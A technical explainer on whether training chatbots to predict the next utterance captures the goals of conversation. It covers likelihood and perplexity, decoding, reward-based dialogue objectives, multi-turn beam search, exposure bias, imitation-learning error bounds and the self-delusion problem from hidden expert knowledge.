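# Next-utterance prediction and the long-term goals of conversation

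## What is next-utterance prediction, and what are people trying to do when they talk?

Next-utterance prediction is a way of training computer programs to hold conversations. Developers gather recorded dialogue, such as film subtitles or help-desk chats, and adjust a statistical model until it gives high probability to the utterance that came next. An utterance, or turn, is what one speaker says before the other speaks. The method needs no hand-written rules or extra labelling, because each recording already contains the utterance the model has to predict.

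People usually talk because they want something, such as a password reset, a date for dinner, or some company, rather than to produce a likely next sentence. Since at least 2015, researchers have worried that training a model on next turns gives it the wrong objective. Judging that concern requires some knowledge of how the training scores a reply and what speakers want.

### How a model scores a reply

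A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. According to Vassar College's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), these probabilities are used to generate new text and to calculate the probability of a whole sequence with the chain rule, which multiplies together the probability of each token given those before it.

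Suppose a user types that a laptop has frozen, and the recorded reply is "restart it now". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model gives "restart" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, "it" 0.5 after "restart", and "now" 0.5 after "restart it". The reply then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. (A real model also predicts a marker for the end of the reply, which the example leaves out.)

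Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. The result is the log-likelihood of the reply:

log 0.4 + log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −0.92 − 0.69 − 0.69 = −2.30

Values closer to zero mean a better fit. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, to maximize the total over all the training data. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) defines the total for a recorded conversation as a sum over turns, each scored given everything before it.

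Perplexity turns the same quantity into an average per word. Here it is the exponential of 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 2.15, as if the model had to choose at each word between roughly two equally likely options. Lower is better, and 1 would mean certainty. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, not whether the laptop started working again.

During training, the model predicts each word from the true preceding words, a practice called teacher forcing. Even if the model gave "what" the highest probability as the first word of the reply, the next prediction would still start from "restart", because the technician in the recording wrote that. The University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* slides use "teacher-forcing" as another name for maximum likelihood training.

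In use, the model has no recorded reply to follow, so each new word has to follow its own earlier output. Decoding is the procedure that picks those words. Suppose "what" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "restart" has 0.4. "What" has many possible continuations, each fairly improbable, so the most probable reply that starts with it, "what happened exactly", has a probability of only 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, while "restart it now" has a probability of 0.1. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, so it starts with "what" and misses the more probable reply. Beam search keeps several partial replies at each step, and with two of them it finds "restart it now". Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so it produces "restart it now" one time in ten. The same trained model can therefore behave quite differently under different decoding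 procedures, and the choice of procedure can affect faults such as the generic reply "I don't know".

### A chatbot trained on nothing else

Most earlier conversational programs relied on hand-written rules or were limited to a narrow domain such as booking flights. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) instead trained a recurrent neural network to predict one person's reply from what another had said. This kind of network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

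Vinyals and Le trained their model on two collections of text. The first, with 30 million tokens of training data, came from an IT help-desk chat service where specialists helped customers with computer problems. A typical exchange was 400 words long. The second was OpenSubtitles, a collection of film dialogue with 62 million training sentences, or 923 million tokens. The subtitle files did not mark who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it, even though the same character may have spoken both.

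The method worked well at prediction. On the help-desk data, the network reached a perplexity of 8 (lower is better), compared with 18 for an n-gram model, an older kind of model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. On the subtitles, the network reached 17 and the n-gram model 28.

The network also produced some passable conversations. In a sample help-desk session about a remote-access fault, it generated questions about the operating system and the error message, then a web page to visit, and the user reported that the connection now worked. In a less successful session about a crashing browser, it generated a question about whether the machine ran Windows XP or Windows 7 after the user had already typed that it ran Linux. The researchers chose which samples to print, so these show what the network could do but not how often.

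For a more systematic test, Vinyals and Le put 200 questions to the subtitle model and to CleverBot, a popular rule-based chatbot, and had four people judge each pair of answers. They counted a verdict when three of the four agreed. The judges preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, with 20 ties and 23 cases of disagreement. They compared only single replies, so the result favours the network on those but has little bearing on longer conversations.

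The network's answers were clearly inconsistent across questions. Its answer to "what is your job?" was that it was a lawyer, but its answer to "what do you do?" was that it was a doctor.

Vinyals and Le wrote that their model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". The network learned to predict the next step, whereas the actual objective of human communication is "typically longer term and based on exchange of information". They made this remark in passing, calling the shortcoming obvious and running no experiment to isolate it. They attributed the lawyer-and-doctor inconsistency to the simplicity of the model and the dataset. The inconsistency is therefore weak evidence against the objective, since a larger model or cleaner data might have fixed it. Three years later, the survey *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) made the point more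 strongly, again as an assertion, writing that such a model "can theoretically never *solve*" dialogue.

The remark also combines two complaints. "Longer term" is about how many future turns count toward a reply's score. "Exchange of information" is about whether the score rewards matching what a person said or achieving something. A developer can change either one without changing the other.

### What speakers are after

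The philosopher Paul Grice had offered an account of conversational purpose forty years earlier, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that people in a conversation normally recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept, rather than exchanging disconnected remarks. They may set this purpose at the start or let it emerge, and in casual conversation it can stay very loose, but at every stage it rules out some possible moves. From this Grice drew the cooperative principle, which says that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage.

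Grice groups more specific maxims under four headings. Under quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Under relation, they should be relevant, and under manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought of talk as one kind of purposive behaviour and compared it to joint tasks such as repairing a car or making a cake. The value of a contribution depends on the stage the task has reached. If I am mixing ingredients for a cake, I do not expect you to hand me an oven cloth, though I might need one later.

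Grice described the purpose of conversation more carefully than Vinyals and Le. He phrased his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, but he said this was too narrow because people also talk to influence or direct what others do. In his account, even a chat over the garden wall has an aim, which is for each person to take up the other's passing interests for the time being. The speakers don't need to want the same thing in the end, just as two people may mend a car together while each hopes to drive away in it and leave the other stranded.

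Grice conceded that quarrels don't fit well with his idea of a tacit contract between speakers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a related problem for theories like his, which is that speakers often have goals other than the ones these theories assume. This is a practical problem for anyone designing a training objective, because conversation has no single goal to write into the program. The goal has to come from the particular exchange, and often from one participant in it.

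Whatever their goal, speakers first have to work to understand each other. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call this work grounding and illustrate it with a recorded exchange. A man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara responds with "have a car?", Alan confirms, and she then answers no. In their analysis, Alan did not manage to ask his question just by uttering it, because a contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting next turn, or continued attention. The process stops when both believe that the utterance has been understood well enough "for current purposes".

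That last condition makes grounding depend on the goal. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time because they needed every digit right, whereas few people repeat gossip back this way. Clark and Brennan add that speakers try to keep their combined effort with the listener low, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A speaker short of time may offer a rough description and let the listener correct it, since that takes the two of them less effort than producing a perfect sentence.

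On this view, the smallest unit of success in conversation spans several turns and involves two people. Barbara's "have a car?" adds no new information, but it is useful because of what it makes possible two turns later. Transcripts contain many such questions, so a model trained on them can learn to ask them. However, the training rewards the model only for matching the transcript, not for clearing up the misunderstanding.

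### Scoring a conversation by its result

Engineers of spoken dialogue systems had been working with explicit goals well before neural chatbots appeared. The tools came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions whose effects may show only later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation; in dialogue the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. A reward is a number that the learner receives after acting, and it may well be zero for most of a conversation. The return adds up the rewards from a given point onwards, often with a discount γ between 0 and 1 on later ones:

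return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If γ is 0, only the reward for the next reply counts, but as γ approaches 1, rewards at the end of the conversation count almost as much.

Suppose that repairing the frozen laptop gives a reward of 1, each turn by the system subtracts 0.1, and future rewards are not discounted. A system that guesses at a remedy straight away and succeeds three times in ten has an expected return of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. One that first asks what happened, and then succeeds eight times in ten, has an expected return of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But if only the first turn counts, asking gets −0.1 and guessing gets 0.2, so a system trained on next-turn reward would learn to guess.

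A model trained by imitation is also a policy. In *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models* (2017), the situation is the input plus the words produced so far, and the action is the next word. Reinforcement learning changes the training signal but can leave the network's architecture unchanged.

Levin and colleagues applied this scheme to whole dialogues in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). They described a dialogue system by its possible states, its possible actions and its strategy for choosing among them. With some assumptions about penalties and how likely each action is to lead to each new state, the system becomes a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Algorithms can then use data to search for the best strategy. If the value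 of each possible ending is known, they can work backwards to calculate the value of every earlier choice. The designer still has to supply the objective, which combines the aspects of the dialogue that matter for the application.

A group at AT&T had proposed a way to set such an objective in 1997. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, defined the performance of a system over a dialogue as task success minus costs:

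performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

For a train-timetable service, success means that the user and system have exchanged the correct departure city, arrival city, time of day and train. The measure κ compares the values exchanged with the correct ones, and is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. The costs cᵢ are quantities such as the number of utterances or repairs, and N puts κ and the costs on a common scale. Users rate their satisfaction after their conversations, and the weights α and wᵢ come from a regression, a statistical fit that estimates how much success and each cost contribute to those ratings.

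Walker and colleagues worked through an example with made-up data for two timetable systems. System A confirmed every detail with a separate question, while system B folded its confirmations into the next question. A did better at the task, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66. But the fitted formula penalized repairs almost twice as heavily as it rewarded success (0.78 to 0.40), and A's dialogues had many more repairs, so B scored higher overall, 0.44 to −0.44. The difference fell short of ordinary statistical significance. The example shows that, depending on the weights, a system that fails more often can score higher if people find it less tiresome.

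The measure also gave no extra credit for finding an express train when a slow one met the request, as its designers pointed out. Researchers later applied it to working systems for e-mail, voice dialling and train schedules. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), a formula fitted on one system could predict ratings of another, but the predictions were much better for the train-schedule system than for the voice-dialling one. All these tasks also required exchanging a short list of facts, and open conversation has no such list.

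### From web text to an assistant

Neural chatbots gave up explicit goals in exchange for breadth, largely because the available data didn't show whether a conversation had achieved its goal. In *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots*, a set of slides from McGill University and OpenAI, Lowe describes a collection of about one million technical-support dialogues from an online channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Lowe noted that the collection would have suited a goal-directed system, except that it preserved only what people typed, with no reward signal to score how each conversation ended. Lowe doubted that training on such fixed collections would ever produce a general-purpose communicator, because it mainly teaches the statistical structure of language and leaves out its function.

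Lowe later helped lead the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) restated the complaint about likelihood in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called predicting the next token on a web page "misaligned" because it is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a web page that opens with a question may continue with more questions, and a good predictor will reproduce that.

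Their remedy set the outline that developers of assistants have broadly followed since. The first stage is pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, most of it not dialogue. The team started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate those replies, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage still maximises the likelihood of text, but the text is now replies that people wrote to be helpful.

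Reward training follows. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies from best to worst. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The difference between two replies' numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one to the other; a gap of 1 corresponds to a chance of about 73 percent. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise this quantity:

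r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the imitation-trained model it started from. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for drifting away from π₀. This penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and it also keeps the finished assistant close to the imitation-trained model.

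People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Better prediction alone evidently does not give users what they ask for. Ouyang and colleagues found further evidence of this in the imitation stage, where more passes through the data kept improving people's ratings even though the fit to held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass. But imitation also accounts for part of the gain, because the model trained only on the contractors' examples already did better than GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt.

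These changes introduced a new kind of score, but it still covered only one reply. In training, the model received a prompt, gave one reply and got a reward, and then the episode ended. Even when the prompt was a dialogue, nothing the user might have said next could affect the reward. The contractors were not the users and had to infer from the prompt alone what its writer wanted. Developers have since experimented with rewards for whole conversations, but reward training for chat usually still scores one reply at a time. With this kind of scoring, raters judge a clarifying question before anyone has answered it.

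## Is predicting every next turn the same as modelling the whole conversation?

Predicting every next turn is the same as modelling the whole conversation during training, because a model that maximises the probability of every recorded turn, given the turns before it, also maximises the probability of the recorded conversations as wholes. The two differ when a system has to choose a reply. The equivalence in training also holds whether or not the recorded speakers achieved anything a user would want.

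### Adding up the turns

Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019), in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, make the argument with the chain rule, applied to turns instead of words. If x₁, x₂, …, x_M are the turns of a conversation, then

log p(conversation) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_M | x₁, …, x_{M−1})

Next-utterance prediction maximises the log-probability of each turn given the turns before it, and these log-probabilities add up to that of the whole conversation. Suppose a user reports a frozen laptop, a technician asks what happened, the user mentions an update, and the technician gives the remedy. If a model gives the question a probability of 0.1 and the remedy 0.2, the technician's side of the conversation scores log 0.1 + log 0.2 = −3.91. Modelling the whole conversation adds no term for how the turns fit together, because each probability already depends on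 everything before it.

The full sum also includes the user's turns. Kulikov and colleagues give each speaker a separate probability model, so a developer who only wants to imitate the technician can drop the user's terms without changing which technician model fits best.

When a technician asks a question now in order to give better advice later, the transcript contains evidence of that planning. A model that fits such transcripts well will ask the question about as often as technicians do, even though nobody scored the outcome. A short horizon is therefore not inherent to likelihood training, and the "longer term" half of Vinyals and Le's complaint needs a different justification. Their subtitle model did have a memory of only one sentence. The chain rule conditions every term on the whole history, so shortening that history loses information about earlier turns, not later ones.

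Imitation and reward therefore respond differently to a change of horizon:

| | One turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | Log-probability of the recorded turn, given the earlier turns | Log-probability of the recorded conversation, which is the sum of the one-turn scores |
| **Reward** | A rating of a single reply, as in the training of InstructGPT | A rating of the finished conversation, such as whether the laptop works |

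The two columns describe the same objective for imitation, but for reward they can lead to different choices, as in the earlier example of guessing at a remedy or asking a question.

Likelihood training and reward training over a whole conversation differ in where the history comes from. In likelihood training it comes from the recording, so the history at turn 4 stays the same whatever the model would have said at turn 2. In reward training, the model's own reply at turn 2 changes what the user says at turn 3, which changes the rewards the model can still get at turn 4. A developer who wants the model to take account of consequences has to introduce a reward or change how the system chooses its replies, since relabelling next-utterance prediction as conversation modelling has no effect.

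### The most probable turn and the most probable conversation

Kulikov and colleagues took the second approach. Choosing the most probable turn each time may not produce the most probable conversation, just as greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable word each time, can miss the most probable reply.

Suppose a model gives "restart it" a probability of 0.3 and "is it plugged in?" a probability of 0.2. Users respond to "restart it" in many ways, and the most likely reply has a probability of only 0.2. They answer the question with "yes" with a probability of 0.7. The most probable exchange that starts with "restart it" therefore has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while the most probable one that starts with the question has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

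This reversal depends on counting only the likeliest future. If a system instead adds up all possible futures, their probabilities sum to 1 after either reply, so "restart it" remains more probable, at 0.3 to 0.2. Kulikov and colleagues point out that an exact search for the most probable next turn already accounts for the future in this way, and that only the approximations of a practical search can make the two choices differ. Sampling also preserves the equivalence, because a system that draws every turn in proportion to its probability draws whole conversations in proportion to theirs.

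Adding up all futures is impractical, so Kulikov and colleagues searched for the likeliest one. Their procedure, multi-turn beam search, works as follows:

1. The system uses beam search to find K candidate replies and notes the log-probability of each.
2. For each candidate, a second model plays the conversation partner and proposes K responses. The system adds each response's log-probability to the candidate's.
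3. The system keeps the K most probable of the resulting K × K two-turn sequences.
4. It extends these sequences turn by turn, cutting back to K each time, for a set number of look-ahead steps.
5. It picks the most probable sequence, sends the first reply in it and discards the rest.

The search can only choose among the original K candidates, so it cannot return a good reply if none of them is good. The computation it requires grows linearly with the number of steps.

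The system also needs some model of a partner it doesn't know. Kulikov and colleagues trained on Persona-Chat, a collection of chats between pairs of crowdworkers playing characters. Each worker sees four or five lines describing their own character, such as "I have two dogs", but cannot see their partner's description. The researchers tried three stand-ins for the partner. The mindless partner is a separate model trained without any character description. The egocentric partner is the system's own model with its own character, as if the other person were a copy of it. The transparent partner is the same model with the other person's true description, which a real system would not have.

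People then chatted with each version for at least five or six turns and rated its replies from 0 to 3. The researchers collected 50 conversations per version and adjusted the scores for how generous or harsh each rater was. The system's own model stayed the same throughout, so differences between versions come from the search, not the training.

| Look-ahead steps | Mindless partner | Egocentric partner | Transparent partner |
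|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.64 |

Human partners scored 2.66, so four steps with the egocentric partner closed a little under a third of the gap. Kulikov and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is fairly small compared with the uncertainty in the scores (standard deviations of 0.16 with no look-ahead and 0.19 with four steps), and they compared 29 versions in all. They attribute the decline at eight steps to the training conversations, which average under seven turns and so give little basis for estimating longer ones. Knowing the partner's true character brought no benefit over assuming a copy.

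The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that more probable conversations are better. Widening an ordinary beam search from 10 candidates to 100 raised the probability of the conversations but lowered their rating from 1.67 to 1.45, because the top candidates were often short and generic. A single look-ahead step with 10 candidates produced conversations about as probable as those from the wide search (average negative log-likelihood of 3.36 against 3.37), yet people rated them 1.80. Look-ahead must therefore have helped in some way other than raising the total probability. A reply that makes the next turn predictable is also not necessarily useful, since even "Goodbye" has a very predictable answer.

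### How far a good imitator can fall short

The chain rule can also show how much success a system may lose by imitating people imperfectly. Suppose the system samples its replies from the probabilities it has learned.

A standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single turn, it is the average of

log [p(reply | history) under the recorded speakers ÷ p(reply | history) under the model]

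over the replies that the recorded speakers give. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If technicians ask a question in half of all cases and the model does so in 43 percent, but the two otherwise match, the divergence is about 0.01 nats.

Per-turn divergences add up, for the same reason that log-probabilities do. The probability of a conversation is a product over turns, so the log of the ratio between two such products is a sum over turns. Taking the average over the recorded speakers' conversations gives

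D(conversation) = D(turn 1) + D(turn 2) + … + D(turn n)

The sum includes only the model's turns, because the user's turns cancel if users respond to a given history in the same way whether a person or a model produced it. At 0.01 nats per turn, 20 model turns add up to 0.2 nats.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this total into a limit on behaviour:

largest difference in the probability of any event ≤ √(D/2)

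The inequality applies to the event "the user's problem was solved". Here √(0.2/2) is about 0.32, so if the recorded speakers succeed 80 percent of the time, the model must succeed at least about 48 percent of the time. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a bound of the same form, with a different measure of distance, for any quality score between 0 and 1, so the argument also covers goals that a conversation can partly meet.

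The 48 percent is a lower bound, and actual performance may be well above it. For example, a model might match the technicians except on 1 percent of turns, when it gives a useless reply that no technician would give. Its divergence is also about 0.01 nats per turn. It completes 20 turns without a useless reply 82 percent of the time, so even if every such reply ruins the conversation, it succeeds in about 0.8 × 0.82 = 65 percent of cases.

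If the error per turn stays the same, the floor drops as conversations get longer, to about 17 percent at 80 turns and zero from 128 turns onwards. The requirement is also strict, because 0.01 nats per turn allows only 0.0005 nats per word in a 20-word reply.

Developers cannot calculate the divergence from a perplexity score alone. The log of perplexity is the sum of the model's error and the unpredictability of the people it imitates, and nobody knows how large the second part is. The help-desk model's perplexity of 8 could mean that it almost perfectly imitates technicians who vary their wording, or that it poorly imitates technicians who mostly follow a script.

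### When one mistake leads to another

Exposure bias is the mismatch between teacher forcing and actual use, where the model continues from its own output. Researchers worry that a mistake can lead to a conversation unlike those in the training data, where the model is more likely to make another. The Pinsker bound already accounts for this because it compares complete conversations, but an older line of analysis gives a faster rate of error growth.

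That analysis comes from imitation learning, in which machines learn tasks such as driving from demonstrations. Training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action is called behaviour cloning, and next-utterance prediction is an instance of it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a learner's errors can compound because its actions influence the situations it meets later. The paper's bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

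*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a calculation to explain why the loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a learner has probability ε of making a mistake at each step until its first mistake, and never recovers from it. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the learner loses that step and every later one. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, it loses about 2 steps on average, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only one step. With 40 steps it loses about 7.2, so doubling the length multiplies the loss by more than three and a half.

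As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, gradually passing control from the expert to the learner. They demonstrated this on a racing game and on Mario Bros. In related methods, an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. For a help-desk model, this would mean asking technicians what they would say next in conversations where the model had already gone wrong, which would cost far more than collecting old chat logs.

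Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias affects language models. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, had GPT-2, a 2019 language model, continue passages from Wikipedia for up to about 500 tokens. They compared its probabilities at each step with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the true source. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. It exceeded what the same per-step error would produce without accumulation by 61 percent with greedy decoding, 70 percent with beam search and 39 percent with ordinary sampling. Perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the per-step error (0.9997), but only weakly with the error per step once the model was continuing its own text (0.40).

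An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if the model's own history were the problem, replacing it with text that people wrote should help a great deal, but it hardly helped. On several automatic measures of quality and diversity, continuations of human text scored within 1 percent of continuations of the model's text, and lengthening the opening from 20 to 60 words made little difference. Even after an opening with its words shuffled, the model soon returned to reasonable prose.

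Part of the disagreement comes from method. He and colleagues used ordinary sampling, which produced much less excess error than greedy or beam search in the later experiment. They also judged the quality of the text, whereas Arora and colleagues added up differences in probability, and text can drift away from its source and still be well written. In both experiments the model wrote alone, with no partner to object that it had misunderstood. A partner can build on a mistake or correct it, as in Barbara's "have a car?". Recorded conversations contain many such repairs, so a model can learn them by imitation, but the calculation behind the square assumes a learner that never recovers.

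Newer models still show a version of the effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If accuracy were constant at p per step and no mistake could be undone, the chance of t correct steps would be pᵗ. A model with 99 percent accuracy would have an even chance of getting about 69 steps right, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy about 693.

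Accuracy fell over successive turns. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Accuracy still fell somewhat when the history had no errors, which the researchers attributed to the length of the text.

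Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training may be responsible. In a transcript full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, so the model's mistake may partly be a correct prediction. This differs from the usual account of exposure bias, in which the model errs because the history is unfamiliar. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, so next-token training does not make it unavoidable. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 family kept a reliable count over many turns when each turn only required adding one.

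### Why length need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that error appears to grow with the square of the length largely because of how earlier researchers measured mistakes. Those researchers took an average error per step and then calculated how much damage it could do over a whole task. Foster and colleagues instead analyse log-loss, the loss that maximum likelihood minimises, over complete sequences.

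By the chain rule, minimising log-loss on every step amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of complete conversations, and statisticians have long had guarantees for that. If Π is the set of models under consideration and n is the number of recorded conversations, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D²(learned conversations, recorded conversations) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, and |Π| is the number of models in the set. Related versions cover infinite sets. The length of the conversations does not appear in the formula.

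The proof is simplest for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. It counts the conversations in which the learner departs from the expert at least once. Up to the first departure, the two have produced the same history, so the count is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the turns. Moving from the expert's histories to the learner's therefore adds no error. A departure can lose at most the whole reward for a conversation, so the total loss is at most that count times the maximum reward per conversation.

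This is compatible with the earlier example, in which the guaranteed success rate fell as conversations grew longer. That example held the error at 0.01 nats per turn whatever the length. But longer recorded conversations also contain more turns to learn from, and under the right conditions the error per turn can fall quickly enough to keep the total steady. Foster and colleagues need three main conditions:

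- The set of models must include the policy of the recorded speakers. This can fail if the speakers act on information that the transcript does not contain.
- The total reward for a conversation must stay within a fixed range, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every turn carries its own reward, the possible loss grows with length.
- The complexity of the set must not grow with length. It helps to use the same parameters at every step, as the networks behind current language models do.

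The guarantee is weaker for people, because they vary what they say. Halving the loss can take four times as many conversations, compared with twice as many for a perfectly consistent expert.

Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks with the same architecture, which satisfied the first condition by design. On a walking simulation and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 500 did not noticeably increase the loss. The one language task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and a small GPT-2-style model did worse on it as the sequences grew longer. The researchers explain that longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy, which breaks the third condition. As evidence, they report that the size of the expert network's weights, an indirect measure of complexity, also grew with length. Human conversation may well resemble the bracket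 task more than the walking simulation, since a longer conversation gives a speaker more to keep track of.

Two of the three researchers then worked with Rohatgi on what happens when the first condition fails. The chain-rule identity still holds, so next-token training still finds the maximum likelihood model of whole sequences, but that model may no longer be the best one available. They construct cases where some model in the set stays close to the source at any length, yet next-token training selects another whose error grows with length. They also prove that no training objective made up of separate scores for each token can avoid this growth in general. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the researchers show that no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simplified class of language models, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

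Any real model only approximates the people it imitates, so we should expect its error to grow somewhat with the length of the conversation. How much it grows depends on how good the approximation is, and neither theorem gives a figure for an actual chatbot.

### Equal to whom, and at what?

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the model will perform about as well as the recorded speakers. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert being imitated is any good. If the technicians in the transcripts fix 60 percent of laptops, a close imitator will fix about 60 percent. Pinsker's inequality limits differences in both directions, so a model that samples from a close imitation cannot do much better than the technicians.

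The comparison is also useful only to the extent that the recorded speakers were pursuing goals that matter to the user. The bound applies to any goal, including repairing a laptop, and it applies to a model trained on film subtitles as much as to one trained on help-desk chats. But film characters seldom repair laptops, so a model that only matches their success rate is of little use to someone who needs that help. The chain rule does not answer this part of Vinyals and Le's complaint. Their help-desk model imitated specialists who were trying to solve the kind of problem its users had, while their subtitle model imitated dialogue that screenwriters had written to entertain an audience.

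Finally, users have to respond to the model's words as earlier users responded to the same words from technicians. The user's turns dropped out of the calculation only because of this assumption. If people give up sooner with a program than with a technician, or describe their problem in less detail, a model could match the technicians on every turn and still solve fewer problems.

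## What does a speaker know that a transcript does not show?

A transcript shows what a speaker wrote, but often not what the speaker knew or wanted at the time. A technician may have the laptop's error log open on another screen, and a friend who asks about your weekend may be about to invite you somewhere. A model trained on the transcript learns how these people talk without getting the information that guided them. The imitation guarantee can fail even if users treat the model exactly as they treated the technician, because the same advice is less likely to be right when the model gives it without access to the log.

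### When a guess becomes evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. A model that fits the records perfectly learns that

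P(a = 1) = P(a = 2) = ½

P(prize | a) = 1

Both statements are true of the expert. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 should conclude that the prize is in box 1.

Now suppose the model has to choose. It has no information about θ, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then continues as it would after a recorded choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

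The model now predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model has counted its own guess as evidence about the world.

Suppose half of the frozen laptops reported to a help desk have a failing disk and half have a faulty driver, and the technicians can tell which from a log that never appears in the chat. The transcripts then contain only correct advice. A model trained on them will recommend reinstalling the driver in half of its conversations, whatever the fault, and will then continue as if the driver were known to be faulty. It gives each piece of advice as often as the technicians did, but it is right only half the time. An adviser without the log ought to ask the user some questions first, but the transcripts contain no examples of this because the technicians never needed to ask.

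Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal reasoning, an intervention, written do(a), sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. The expert's choice depended on θ but the model's did not, so the model's choice says nothing about where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The model can still learn from what happens next. A frog found in the box, or a report that the laptop still freezes, is an ordinary observation and counts fully as evidence.

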